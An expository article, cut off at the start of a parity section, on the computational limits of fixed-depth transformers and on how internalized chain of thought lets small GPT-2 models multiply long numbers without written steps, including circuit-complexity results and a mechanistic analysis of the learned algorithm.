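# Internalized chain of thought and the limits of fixed-depth transformers

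## One forward pass, written steps, and the apparent conflict

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before it answers. Models that write these steps do much better at arithmetic, logic puzzles and other multi-stage problems than models that answer at once. Yet researchers have sometimes trained a model to stop writing the steps and still give the same answers. They start with a model that learned a task with written steps and keep training it while they remove the steps from its examples. This further training is called internalization.

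Researchers in the theory of computation have separately studied how much a language model can compute between reading a question and writing the next word. Their main result is a limit that, for some tasks, seems to rule out what internalization achieves. Whether the two actually conflict depends on details of how these models run.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output one new token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the computation in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey for complexity theorists. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token itself to one for its position in the text. The vectors then go through L layers, each with two steps.

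The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Each position i has a query vector q, which the layer compares with a key vector k at every position up to and including i. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the value vectors v at those positions:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{i}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)$$

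Here d_key is the length of the key vectors. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write more text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again.

A vector in layer 5 can depend on vectors in layer 4 but not on those in layer 6. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore take at most L sequential steps within one pass. A longer question adds parallel computation but no further sequential steps. Stored vectors from earlier tokens don't raise the limit either, because whatever a later position reads from layer 4 goes into layer 5. Information can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through a token that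 the model writes and then reads as input. A model that writes T tokens can therefore link T passes in sequence, while a model that answers at once has a single pass.

### Circuits as a measure of depth

Theorists make "height" precise with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes bits as input and passes them through a network of gates without loops, where each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route through the network, and therefore the number of operations that must happen one after another even when gates work in parallel. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n, and theorists study how size and depth grow with n. In all three classes below, size grows no faster than some polynomial in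 n, such as n² or n³.

The smallest class is AC0. Its circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. To decide whether a string contains two 1s in a row, for example, a circuit can use one AND gate for each neighbouring pair and a single OR gate to combine the results. This takes two levels of gates for a string of any length. Adding two binary numbers is also in AC0, even though the method taught in school carries from right to left, one column at a time. A carry enters a column exactly when some column further right holds two 1s and every column in between holds at least one 1. A circuit can test that condition for all pairs of columns at once, so it doesn't need to compute the carries in sequence.

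TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. These gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, which allows counting. A single majority gate can determine whether most of n voters said yes. No AC0 family can do this, which is one of the few proven separations in the area.

NC1 circuits use only two-input gates, but their depth can grow as the logarithm of n. For example, a circuit might receive a sequence of n shuffles of five cards and have to compute where the cards end up. It can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds, and each combination needs only a small circuit of fixed size.

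AC0 is strictly contained in TC0, and TC0 is contained in NC1 (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, 2026). Researchers generally believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but no one has proved it. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow concludes that the year's landmark proof about algebraic circuits offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

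### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that each value inside the network has at most c log n bits when the input has n tokens, for some constant c. That is enough for one position to store a pointer to another, and too little to pack the whole input into a single vector. Under this assumption a threshold circuit of polynomial size can reproduce a transformer with d layers, and the depth of the circuit is

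$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)\,d$$

where d⊕ is the (constant) depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. The input length n does not appear in the expression, and that is the whole point.

The proof rests on a lookup table. A function whose input has c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can simply contain the full table. One AND gate recognises each possible input, and OR gates collect the rows on which a given output bit is 1. With the NOT gates this makes a depth of three, no matter how intricate the function is. Merrill and Sabharwal then rebuild a layer piece by piece:

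1. A table computes the attention score for each pair of positions, all pairs at once. Depth 3.
2. An adding circuit sums the scores at each position, to normalise them. Depth d⊕.
3. A table divides each score by that sum and multiplies it by the vector it belongs to. Depth 3.
4. An adding circuit sums the n weighted vectors. Depth d⊕.
5. A table does the rest of the work at each position, including the feed-forward network. Depth 3.

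That gives 9 + 2d⊕ per layer, and turning tokens into vectors at the start adds another 3. Only the sums combine more than a handful of bits, and only they need majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one program with very little memory can print the right circuit for every n. Without that condition, the bound would be hard to interpret, because a family of unrelated circuits can have the answers to undecidable problems built in.

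If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, the theorem implies that no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations or decide, for every context-free grammar and string, whether the grammar generates the string. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to each layer processing all positions in parallel, the same property that made transformers easy to train at scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will face a similar limit. They also say the restriction could help learning by narrowing what the network can represent, but they have no evidence for this.

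The theorem applies only to exact solutions, meaning those correct on every input. It is asymptotic, so it does not rule out a transformer solving a hard problem easily when n is small. It also assumes that the model answers immediately, so the proof no longer applies once the model reads its own output.

Real models use 16 or 32 bits however long the input is, and they round after every addition. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for this case, showing that a forward pass with a constant number of bits stays within AC0. In 16-bit floating point, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so a running total of 1s gets stuck there. More generally, rounded addition preserves order, meaning that a larger total stays at least as large after the same number is added to both. Li and colleagues proved that a process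 with this property can never cycle the way a counter does. Classical results on automata then place the sum in AC0, so a forward pass cannot even count correctly when the input is long enough.

TC0 is the usual yardstick for practical purposes, while AC0 is a stricter limit that applies when inputs become very long. The base-2 logarithm of 65,536 is 16, so logarithmic precision allows about 16 bits per value at the input lengths current models handle. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe logarithmic precision as the common choice, partly because a transformer with constant precision cannot spread its attention evenly over a growing input.

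Both limits are also close to exact. Li and colleagues showed that if vector width can grow polynomially in n, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0, and those with constant precision everything in AC0, though the weights may differ for each input length. So a proof that a task lies in TC0 is good evidence that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show whether training will find them.

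### What written steps add

How much a chain of thought helps depends on how its length grows with the input. A chain of logarithmic length adds almost nothing. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer with such a chain can solve only problems that are solvable in logarithmic memory. They knew of no concrete reasoning problem on which the chain would help. Li and colleagues then tightened the bound to TC0 for logarithmic precision (with fixed-point numbers) and AC0 for constant precision, the same bounds that apply without a chain.

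In their argument, each written token is a bit, so there are 2^T possible chains of length T, and only n when T is log n. A circuit can check all n chains in parallel. For each one, it checks at every token simultaneously whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the corresponding answer. Replacing the serial process with this parallel search adds only constant depth. For chains of length n, the same method would need 2^n copies of the checking circuit.

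A transformer can do state tracking, which means working out the current state of a system after a sequence of updates, once it writes about one step per input token. The standard model of such a system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the symbol. A transformer can imitate the automaton by writing the current state after each symbol, so each pass computes only one transition. In the card example, it writes the order of the five cards after every shuffle. Without written steps, transformers of fixed depth cannot simulate all automata unless TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with linear-length chains can solve only problems that a conventional machine can solve in roughly quadratic time.

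Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can use T written steps to reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep the circuit is. The construction uses one step per gate. The vector for each position specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier bits it takes as input. Attention fetches the two bits, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit as a token, so the chain doesn't need to resemble an explanation in words. For a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", the chain is two tokens long, first the value of "not x₁" and then the answer. Because the model can read each written bit as input, its full depth is available again for the next gate.

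Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers solve exactly the problems in P when the number of written steps can be any polynomial in n. The constructions behind the positive results idealise the network somewhat. Merrill and Sabharwal's uses attention that averages evenly over the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised version of the normalisation step in real transformers. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

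### Internalization, and where the conflict lies

To internalize a chain of thought, trainers first train a model on examples that contain a question, all the working and the answer. They then delete a little of the working, continue training until the model has adjusted, and repeat this until only the question and answer remain. At each stage the model still writes most of the steps it knows and has to make up for a few missing ones inside its layers. The best-known success is long multiplication, where the finished model gives the product without writing any steps.

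Some models lose almost no accuracy when their written steps are removed. This is puzzling because, according to the theorems, written steps add substantial computational power, so removing them should lower accuracy.

He and colleagues showed that training cannot overcome the limits in the theorems. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it over a given distribution of inputs. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is such a circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, whatever the training method. If a task's ceiling is below 1, a model that solves it perfectly with a chain of thought must lose accuracy without one once the inputs are long enough. This also applies to internalization, which changes the weights, because the theorem holds for all weights.

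Circuit classes classify problems, while a chain of thought records one procedure for solving a problem, so a task that people or models usually solve in steps is not necessarily serial in the theorem's sense. Binary addition is one example, and counting is another. Tallying the 1s in a string of n bits takes n written steps, but a single attention layer can get the same information at once by averaging over all positions. A model that stops writing out its steps may therefore be running a different, shallower algorithm rather than doing the old steps silently.

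Many results concern only the worst case. They establish that a task is inherently serial, meaning that no constant-depth circuit family of polynomial size solves it on every input. He and colleagues note that such circuits may still succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. A model could therefore score near 100 percent on random examples without contradicting these results. He and colleagues reserve the term "maximally serial" for tasks on which every such circuit does at most negligibly better than guessing. Success on long inputs without a chain of thought would be inexplicable only for these tasks.

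Whether a chain can be internalized involves several questions that need different evidence. One is whether the task is expressible in one pass, meaning that some setting of the weights solves it at every length. Answering that requires a proof, and experiments provide only indirect evidence. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that if a transformer generalises perfectly to harder instances than those it trained on, that is a hint that the problem is in TC0. Failure to generalise is much weaker evidence that the problem is outside TC0, because the right weights may exist even if training didn't find them.

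Li and colleagues probed whether a task is learnable, in the sense that training finds weights that solve it. A chain of thought gives a model more serial computation, but in training it also provides more labels, because the model learns to predict every intermediate result. To separate these effects, they trained transformers on the final answer alone, on a full chain, or with hints. With hints, the model had to predict the intermediate results at the positions of the input tokens but could not read them back, so it still had only one pass. Accuracy with hints was always at least as good as accuracy from answers alone. Both conditions used the same architecture and a single pass, so any advantage must come from the better training signal rather than from greater expressive power.

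The comparison between hints and full chains suggests instead that depth is the constraint. On addition modulo 7, which lies in TC0, transformers with few layers did well with hints at moderate lengths. On three tasks that theorists believe are serial, full chains beat hints by a wide margin, especially in shallow networks. Gradually removing written steps plausibly works as hints do, by teaching the model the intermediate results before it has to do without them. If so, it can help training find solutions the model can already express, but it cannot extend what the model can express.

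The theorems give almost no guidance on the input length at which a model of given depth fails. They show only that it fails beyond some n, which may depend on the depth and size of the circuit. By a rough calculation, a network with 12 layers gets through 12 steps of a serial procedure if each layer manages one step. If each layer can instead combine neighbouring partial results in pairs, as in the card circuit, 12 layers cover 2¹², or 4,096, elements. Both networks fail on long enough inputs, but only the first would fail on a benchmark with inputs of 20 elements. In experiments with small transformers, He and colleagues found that accuracy without a chain of thought held up on short inputs and then collapsed at a length that grew with the number of layers.

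## Long multiplication

A small twelve-layer transformer has learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out the intermediate results that fill a page in the school method. Most of those results can be computed in any order, and even carrying, which seems to require going digit by digit, doesn't. The model therefore doesn't have to fit a long serial procedure into a few layers.

### Columns and carries

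Long multiplication of 47 by 86 multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the products in each column. The units column gets 7 × 6 = 42, the tens column gets 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and the hundreds column gets 4 × 8 = 32. The units column keeps the 2 of 42 and carries 4, which turns 80 into 84. The tens column keeps 4 and carries 8, which turns 32 into 40. The hundreds column keeps 0 and carries 4 into the thousands column, so the product is 4042.

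Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write a_i and b_j for the digits of the two factors. The column total s_k, the answer digit c_k and the carry r_k are then

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{s_k+r_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

with no carry into the units column. No digit product depends on another, so a circuit can compute all of them simultaneously (n² of them for two n-digit numbers), and then all the column totals simultaneously. Only the carries form a chain, because the formula for r_k contains r_{k−1}.

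A different formula avoids the chain. The carry into the hundreds column is the number of whole hundreds in everything to its right. For 47 × 86 that is 42 + 10 × 80 = 842, which contains eight hundreds. The carry into the thousands column is the number of whole thousands in 842 + 3200 = 4042. In general,

$$r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{s_0+10\,s_1+\dots+10^k s_k}{10^{k+1}}\right\rfloor$$

The right-hand side contains no earlier carry, so a circuit can compute every carry in parallel, although it must add many numbers for each one. The circuit depth needed for multiplication therefore depends on how quickly a circuit can add many numbers at once, a problem complexity theorists call iterated addition.

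### Adding many numbers in constant depth

With two-input gates, iterated addition takes logarithmic depth. Viola and Nethaji (2009), in *Arithmetic in Log-Depth Circuits*, explain the standard trick, which replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. The three bits at each binary position add up to at most 3, which fits in two bits. The low bit goes into the first new number, and the high bit, shifted one place left, goes into the second. For example, 5 + 3 + 7 becomes 1 + 14. A circuit does this at all positions at once, with a few gates for each. Every round removes about a third of the numbers, so the number of rounds grows as log n. This places multiplication in NC1.

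Threshold gates make the rounds unnecessary. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its input bits reaches some fixed value. A majority gate is the special case in which all the weights are equal and the value is half the number of inputs. Kayal and Hegde (2015), in *Topics in Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes, build the whole adder from such gates:

1. To find the carry into a column, ignore that column and everything to its left, and call the total of what remains t. This t is a weighted sum of input bits, with powers of two as weights, so a single gate can test whether t reaches any given value.
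2. Each bit of the carry equals 1 exactly when t lies in one of a fixed list of intervals, and the list has at most about n entries. Two gates test each interval and an OR gate combines the results. In the decimal example, the carry into the hundreds is 8 because 842 reaches 800 and does not reach 900.
3. Each bit of the answer is the parity of the bits in its column together with the lowest bit of the carry: it is 1 when the number of 1s among them is odd. The circuit compares that number with every odd value simultaneously.

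The finished circuit has depth 5 and on the order of n³ gates. To multiply, it needs one more level in front, with n² AND gates that each multiply two bits.

Theorists have since found the minimum depth. Chandra and colleagues showed in 1984 that constant depth is enough for multiplication, and Siu and Bruck later reduced the depth to 4. In *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*, Siu and Roychowdhury showed that threshold circuits, which they called neural networks, can do iterated addition in depth 2 and multiplication in depth 3. In their construction, two levels of gates compute each bit of the sum by testing whether a weighted sum of the inputs falls into one of polynomially many intervals. The weights are exponentially large, but by a theorem of Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov, a circuit of the same depth with small weights can replace this one. Multiplication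 adds a third level to form the bit products.

Neither depth can be reduced. The last bit of a sum is the parity of the last bits of the inputs, and no single threshold gate computes parity, so iterated addition needs at least two levels. *Threshold circuits of bounded depth*, by Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, gives the lower bound for multiplication by showing that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute more at depth 3 than at depth 2.

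Constant depth is even enough to multiply n numbers of n bits each, although each multiplication seems to need the result of the one before. Kayal and Hegde's notes describe the method. The circuit first replaces each number with its remainders modulo many small primes. For each prime, a lookup then turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat, so 2, 4, 5 and 6 are the second, fourth, fifth and third powers. To multiply these four numbers, the circuit adds the exponents to get 14, which is 2 after dropping two full cycles of six. The product therefore has the same remainder as 3², which is 2 (2 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 240 = 34 × 7 + 2). A final weighted sum recovers the product from its remainders. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) lists addition, iterated addition, multiplication and iterated multiplication as TC0 operations,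 in the strict sense that a very simple program can describe the circuits for every input length.

A transformer's forward pass consists largely of multiplications and long sums. Li and colleagues point out that the proofs that limit the forward pass to TC0 rely on those operations being in TC0.

### How many bits a transformer needs

Multiplication does need the counting ability that separates TC0 from AC0. To count the 1s in 1011, put a zero between neighbouring digits and multiply by a number with 1s in the same places:

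$$1000101\times 1010101 = 1010203020201$$

The middle digit of the result is 3, the number of 1s. A circuit that multiplies can therefore count, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Kayal and Hegde prove that multiplication is not in AC0 using a binary version of this construction, with enough zeros between the bits to leave room for the total.

This matters because, as Li and colleagues proved, a forward pass with a fixed number of bits per value stays within AC0. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied this to transformers that write a product token by token without intermediate steps. If the number of bits and the number of layers are both fixed, no polynomial growth in width is enough to multiply at every input length n. If the number of bits grows as log n, a fixed number of layers is enough at every length,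 with width growing as n². Both results hold in any number base, including the decimal that language models use.

Feng and colleagues also trained transformers with 3 and 5 layers from scratch on up to 51.2 million examples, once with 32-bit numbers and once with bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In base 10, the 16-bit networks lost much of their accuracy at 3 digits with 3 layers and at 4 digits with 5 layers, while the 32-bit networks did better. A drop at so few digits is plausible by a rough calculation, since bfloat16 has 8 significant bits and so represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, while a column of four digit products can reach 4 × 81 = 324. But a network can spread a total over several values, and low precision also makes training harder, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that its mechanism caused the drop.

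The theory gives no reason to expect that 32-bit transformers need written steps to multiply numbers of ordinary length. Whether they can be trained to multiply without those steps is a separate question.

### Removing the steps one token at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced Stepwise Internalization, the best-known method of internalization. In an earlier and more elaborate method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) trained one network to write the steps, a second to predict the first one's internal vectors directly from the question, and a third to produce the answer from those predictions. The paper described the aim as moving reasoning from the "horizontal" direction, along the text, to the "vertical" direction, up through the layers. With GPT-2 Medium, a mid-sized version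 of OpenAI's 2019 language model, this earlier method worked for multiplying numbers of up to five digits each.

The 2024 method needs only one network and ordinary training examples. Each example contains a question x, a chain of m tokens z₁ to z_m, and an answer y. The chain follows the school method row by row, with every number written backwards so that the units digit comes first. In this format 47 × 86 becomes the question "7 4 * 6 8", the chain "2 8 2 + 0 6 7 3" and the answer "2 4 0 4". The chain contains the two rows 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3760. For longer numbers it also contains a running sum after each additional row. The loss at training step t is

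$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\;z_{1+\min(s(t),m)},\dots,z_m \mid x\big),\qquad s(t)=\left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T}\right\rfloor$$

where T is the number of steps in an epoch, one run through the training data, and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. When s(t) reaches 1, the first token of the chain disappears from every example, and the model has to continue straight from the question to the second token.

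For multiplication, Deng and colleagues remove 8 chain-of-thought tokens per epoch (Δ = 8). With about 808,000 training examples and 32 examples per step, that is one token roughly every 3,150 steps. Removing the whole chain takes 6 epochs for a 4-by-4-digit product, which has 46 tokens, and 31 epochs for a 9-by-9-digit product, which has 246.

Each removal changes the task abruptly, and in early experiments training often became unstable. Deng and colleagues found two causes and addressed both. First, AdamW, the algorithm that updates the weights, scales its updates by running averages of past gradients, and those averages are misleading just after the loss has changed. They therefore reset the averages at each removal. Second, a model that fits one stage perfectly has not been trained on the next, so they sometimes removed extra tokens at random. The number of extra tokens, o, is drawn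 with probability proportional to exp(−4o). It is 0 in about 98 percent of cases, and in the remaining 2 percent the model trains early on a shorter chain.

On 7-by-7 products they tested what happens without each ingredient:

- Without the random extra removals, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 tokens had gone and never recovered.
- Without the resets, accuracy collapsed at around 100.
- With 16 tokens per epoch in place of 8, training failed to converge.
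- Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the chain's early tokens are easier to absorb because the model can spread the missing work over all the positions of the question, whereas the last steps depend on earlier ones and must be computed in the few positions between the end of the chain and the answer. Training was unstable even with the complete recipe. Accuracy on 7-by-7 products once fell to zero before recovering, and one run on 9-by-9 products succeeded while another that differed only in its random seed failed.

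When it worked, it worked very well. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, gave these shares of fully correct products:

| Training of GPT-2 Small | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written steps throughout | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On answers alone | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| With the 2023 distillation method | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| With stepwise removal | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
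| *Tokens in the full chain* | *46* | *74* | *148* | *246* |

On 9-by-9-digit multiplication, the internalized model ran 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues remark that 12 layers are far fewer than the number of steps in the chain. The difference is less surprising given that the minimum circuit depth for multiplication is 3. The chain's 246 tokens reflect how much a person writes when working the problem by hand, and most of those written steps could be done in parallel.

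Chain length also poorly predicted how well internalization worked. Long multiplication chains could be internalized with hardly any loss of accuracy, but the method did worse when Deng and colleagues applied it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose chains are far shorter, with a median of only about 20 tokens once reduced to equations. Mistral 7B, a model about sixty times the size of GPT-2 Small, solved 68 percent of the problems with written steps, 51 percent after internalization and 38 percent when trained on answers alone. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 74, 31 and 28 percent, so internalization kept almost none of the gain from written steps. Word problems differ from multiplication in many ways, including that each problem calls for a different procedure, so these results don't show which difference made internalization harder.

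### From 11 digits to 20

In the 2024 paper, GPT-2 Small failed to internalize the whole chain of thought for 11-by-11-digit products, and its accuracy without any written steps was zero. A partly internalized version, which still wrote out the later part of the chain, got 74 percent right, according to the code repository *Internalize CoT Step by Step*. A natural interpretation was that 12 layers were too few to do the whole computation without written steps.

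Deng and colleagues already had evidence against depth as the bottleneck. They had tried a different chain, in which the model adds the rows in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. This tree has far fewer levels than a running sum, so it should have been easier to internalize if depth were the bottleneck. Yet it reached 95 percent on 9-by-9 products and also failed on 11-by-11.

In July 2024, Deng announced that a 12-layer GPT-2 with an internalized chain of thought could multiply 20-digit numbers with 99.5 percent accuracy. *Implicit Chain-of-Thought*, the abstract of a later talk by Deng, gives the same figure for 20-by-20 products. The model in the failed 11-digit run also had 12 layers, so that failure came from training.

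According to the repository, the experiments in the paper used a separate model for each number of digits, whereas the model behind Deng's online demonstration trained on a mixture of lengths. Training on short products may have helped the model learn long ones, but no published comparison isolates the effect. Earlier work by Shen and colleagues offers some support. Deng and colleagues report that Shen's group mixed shorter and longer products in the training data and got GPT-2 Small to 14-by-14 multiplication with no chain of thought to internalize. Larger models also get further on answers alone. MathGLM, an arithmetic model with 2 billion parameters, reached 95 percent on 4-by-4 products and 90 percent on 5-by-5. The claim that standard training fails beyond 4-by-4 therefore holds for a small model trained on examples of a single length, but not in general.

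### Inside a network that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated what an internalized model computes in place of the steps it used to write out. They studied the smallest case they found in which direct training fails and internalization succeeds, which was computing products of two 4-digit numbers with a transformer that has 2 layers and 4 attention heads per layer. (A head is one of the attention computations that a layer runs in parallel.) They trained two such networks from scratch on the same 80,800 products. The internalized network got 100 percent of the test products right. The network trained on answers alone got about 1 percent right, although 81 percent of its individual digits were correct. Training it for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not change the result, nor did using a network with 12 layers and 8 heads.

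Bai and colleagues tested which input digits affect each answer digit by replacing one input digit at a time with a random one and measuring how the model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the column formula, the answer digit c_k depends on every product a_i b_j with i + j ≤ k. The internalized network showed this pattern, but in the directly trained network, the middle answer digits lacked the required dependence on the early input digits.

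Bai and colleagues then tested for one particular intermediate quantity, the column total with the incoming carry added:

$$\hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1}$$

In 47 × 86 these values are 42, 84 and 40. The last digit of ĉ_k is the answer digit, and the remaining digits are the next carry. Bai and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each answer position, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the entries in the network's internal vector. The probe recovered ĉ_k far more accurately from the internalized network than from the other network.

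The attention patterns show how the network assembles this quantity. In the first layer, each head at each position attends to one digit from each factor, and the layer stores information about their product in the vector at that position. In the second layer, the position that produces an answer digit attends to the few earlier positions that hold the products it needs. Bai and colleagues call these steps caching and retrieving. For the hundreds digit c₂, the products are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ for the column itself, and a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀ for the carry. The first layer stores a₂b₀ at the position of the input digit b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂, and a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ at the position of the first answer digit. The second layer reads all three positions. Bai and colleagues could not determine how the network obtains a₀b₀, which has little influence on this digit.

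The trained network uses a different algorithm from the one in its training chains. The chains work row by row, multiplying the whole first factor by one digit of the second and adding each result to a running sum. The network collects single-digit products by column, which is close to the shallow procedure used in the circuit constructions, even though none of its training examples had that form.

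The model writes the units digit first, and each later digit gets its own forward pass with the earlier digits as input. Those earlier digits don't contain the carry, but they make it easier to compute. Once the model has written the 2 and the 4 of 4042, the carry into the hundreds is exactly (842 − 42)/100 = 8, with no rounding down. In general, ĉ_k becomes a weighted sum of digit products and digits already written, with each column weighted a tenth as much as the one to its left. Bai and colleagues don't establish whether the network uses this shortcut. The shortcut isn't needed in theory, since a threshold circuit can compute every digit without the others as input.

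### How the network represents digits

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors, and an average is not a product. What it provides is a label for the pair. If the head puts a share α of its attention on a_i and the rest on b_j, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

where A_i and B_j are the vectors that the head assigns to the two digits. Over all pairs of digits these outputs form what geometers call a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. In a three-dimensional projection, Bai and colleagues saw ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Within each cluster was a smaller copy of the same arrangement, one point for each value of the second. As long as different pairs land in different places, the feed-forward network that follows can map each place to the right product.

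Bai and colleagues could approximate the network's digit vectors by combining a few waves that repeat every 10, 5 or 2 digits. In the last layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, the odd digits form a parallel one, and digits that differ by 5 sit opposite each other. This arrangement suits a calculation that ends with "modulo 10", because a digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine it. The directly trained network's digit vectors showed no obvious pattern.

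Bai and colleagues fitted six wave functions, which accounted for a median of 84 percent of the variance in the vectors for input digits and 99 percent in the final layer. The final-layer result is strong evidence of the structure. The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence, because six functions fitted to only ten numbers would account for more than half of the variance even in pure noise. Bai and colleagues also report perfect fits after adding the remaining frequencies, but a full set of waves can fit any ten numbers perfectly.

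### Learning without written steps

During direct training, the network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit almost at once, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits in between, which have the most products in or just to the right of their columns. The error on those four stayed level for the rest of training, even though they were the only remaining source of error. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a milder version of this for five-digit numbers multiplied by a single digit, where transformers learn the answer digits semi-independently.

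Bai and colleagues concluded that the directly trained network had settled into a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. To test this, they used a linear readout from two heads in the second layer to predict ĉ_k at each answer position, and added the squared error of that prediction to the loss. The training examples still contained only questions and answers. With the extra loss term, the same 2-layer network reached 99 percent. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. It also developed a similar pattern of caching and retrieving, and one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

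All three networks had the same two layers and four heads, and two of them learned to store and retrieve intermediate information. The third could also have solved the task with the right weights, but training on answers alone did not find them. This is evidence against the explanation in a University of Chicago news article, which attributes the failure of direct training to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information.

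The written steps here helped guide training but were not computationally necessary. The extra loss term serves the same purpose as the hints in Li and colleagues' experiments, where a model had to predict intermediate results that it could not read back. In both cases, the extra signal trains the network to compute useful intermediate quantities. Theorists have since proved that internalization has this kind of benefit on the simpler task of parity. Bai and colleagues note that their remedy is specific to multiplication, since someone had to know that ĉ_k was the right quantity. Internalization doesn't require that knowledge, only examples with the working written out.

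The success is therefore consistent with the theorems about fixed depth, and it does not suggest that internalization would succeed on a task outside TC0. Even within arithmetic, evaluating a deeply nested expression, where results feed into further operations, is harder than computing a single product.

### Longer numbers

Deng has published results for numbers of up to twenty digits, and the theory doesn't establish how much further GPT-2 Small could go. Feng and colleagues' theorem guarantees success at every length by letting the width of the vectors grow as n² and the number of bits as log n. A trained model has a fixed width and number of bits, so it must fail at some length. The n² is only what their construction uses, and a cleverer one might need less.

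The small network's mechanism may be hard to scale to longer numbers. A 4-by-4 product has 16 digit pairs and a 20-by-20 product has 400, while the number of input digits only rises from 8 to 40. If every head stores one pair per position, the number of heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of digits. A deeper network can spread the pairs over several layers, and the head that attended to many digits at once suggests that fewer heads might be enough. Bai and colleagues analyzed only the 4-by-4 case, so how the 20-digit model handles the additional pairs is unknown.

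Training also gets harder as the numbers get longer. The chain grows roughly as the square of the number of digits, and so does the number of epochs needed to remove it at a fixed rate. Deng and colleagues found that removing it faster can make training fail, and Deng later succeeded at 20 digits with a different mixture of training data. A failure at 30 digits could therefore come from the removal schedule or the data as easily as from the size of the network.

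It is also unclear whether these models have learned a procedure that works for any length. In the 2024 paper, each model was trained and tested on numbers of a single length, so the accuracies don't measure performance on longer inputs. Testing a model on 25-digit numbers after training it on numbers of at most 20 digits would help to show whether it had learned a general method or one that works only for the lengths in its training data.

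## Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. To study how networks learn, theorists use a variant called k-parity, in which the answer depends on only k of the n input bits. For example, if the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 9, the answer is the parity of those three bits. The learner has to work out the relevant positions from examples. These positions are the same in every example, so a network can store them in its weights.

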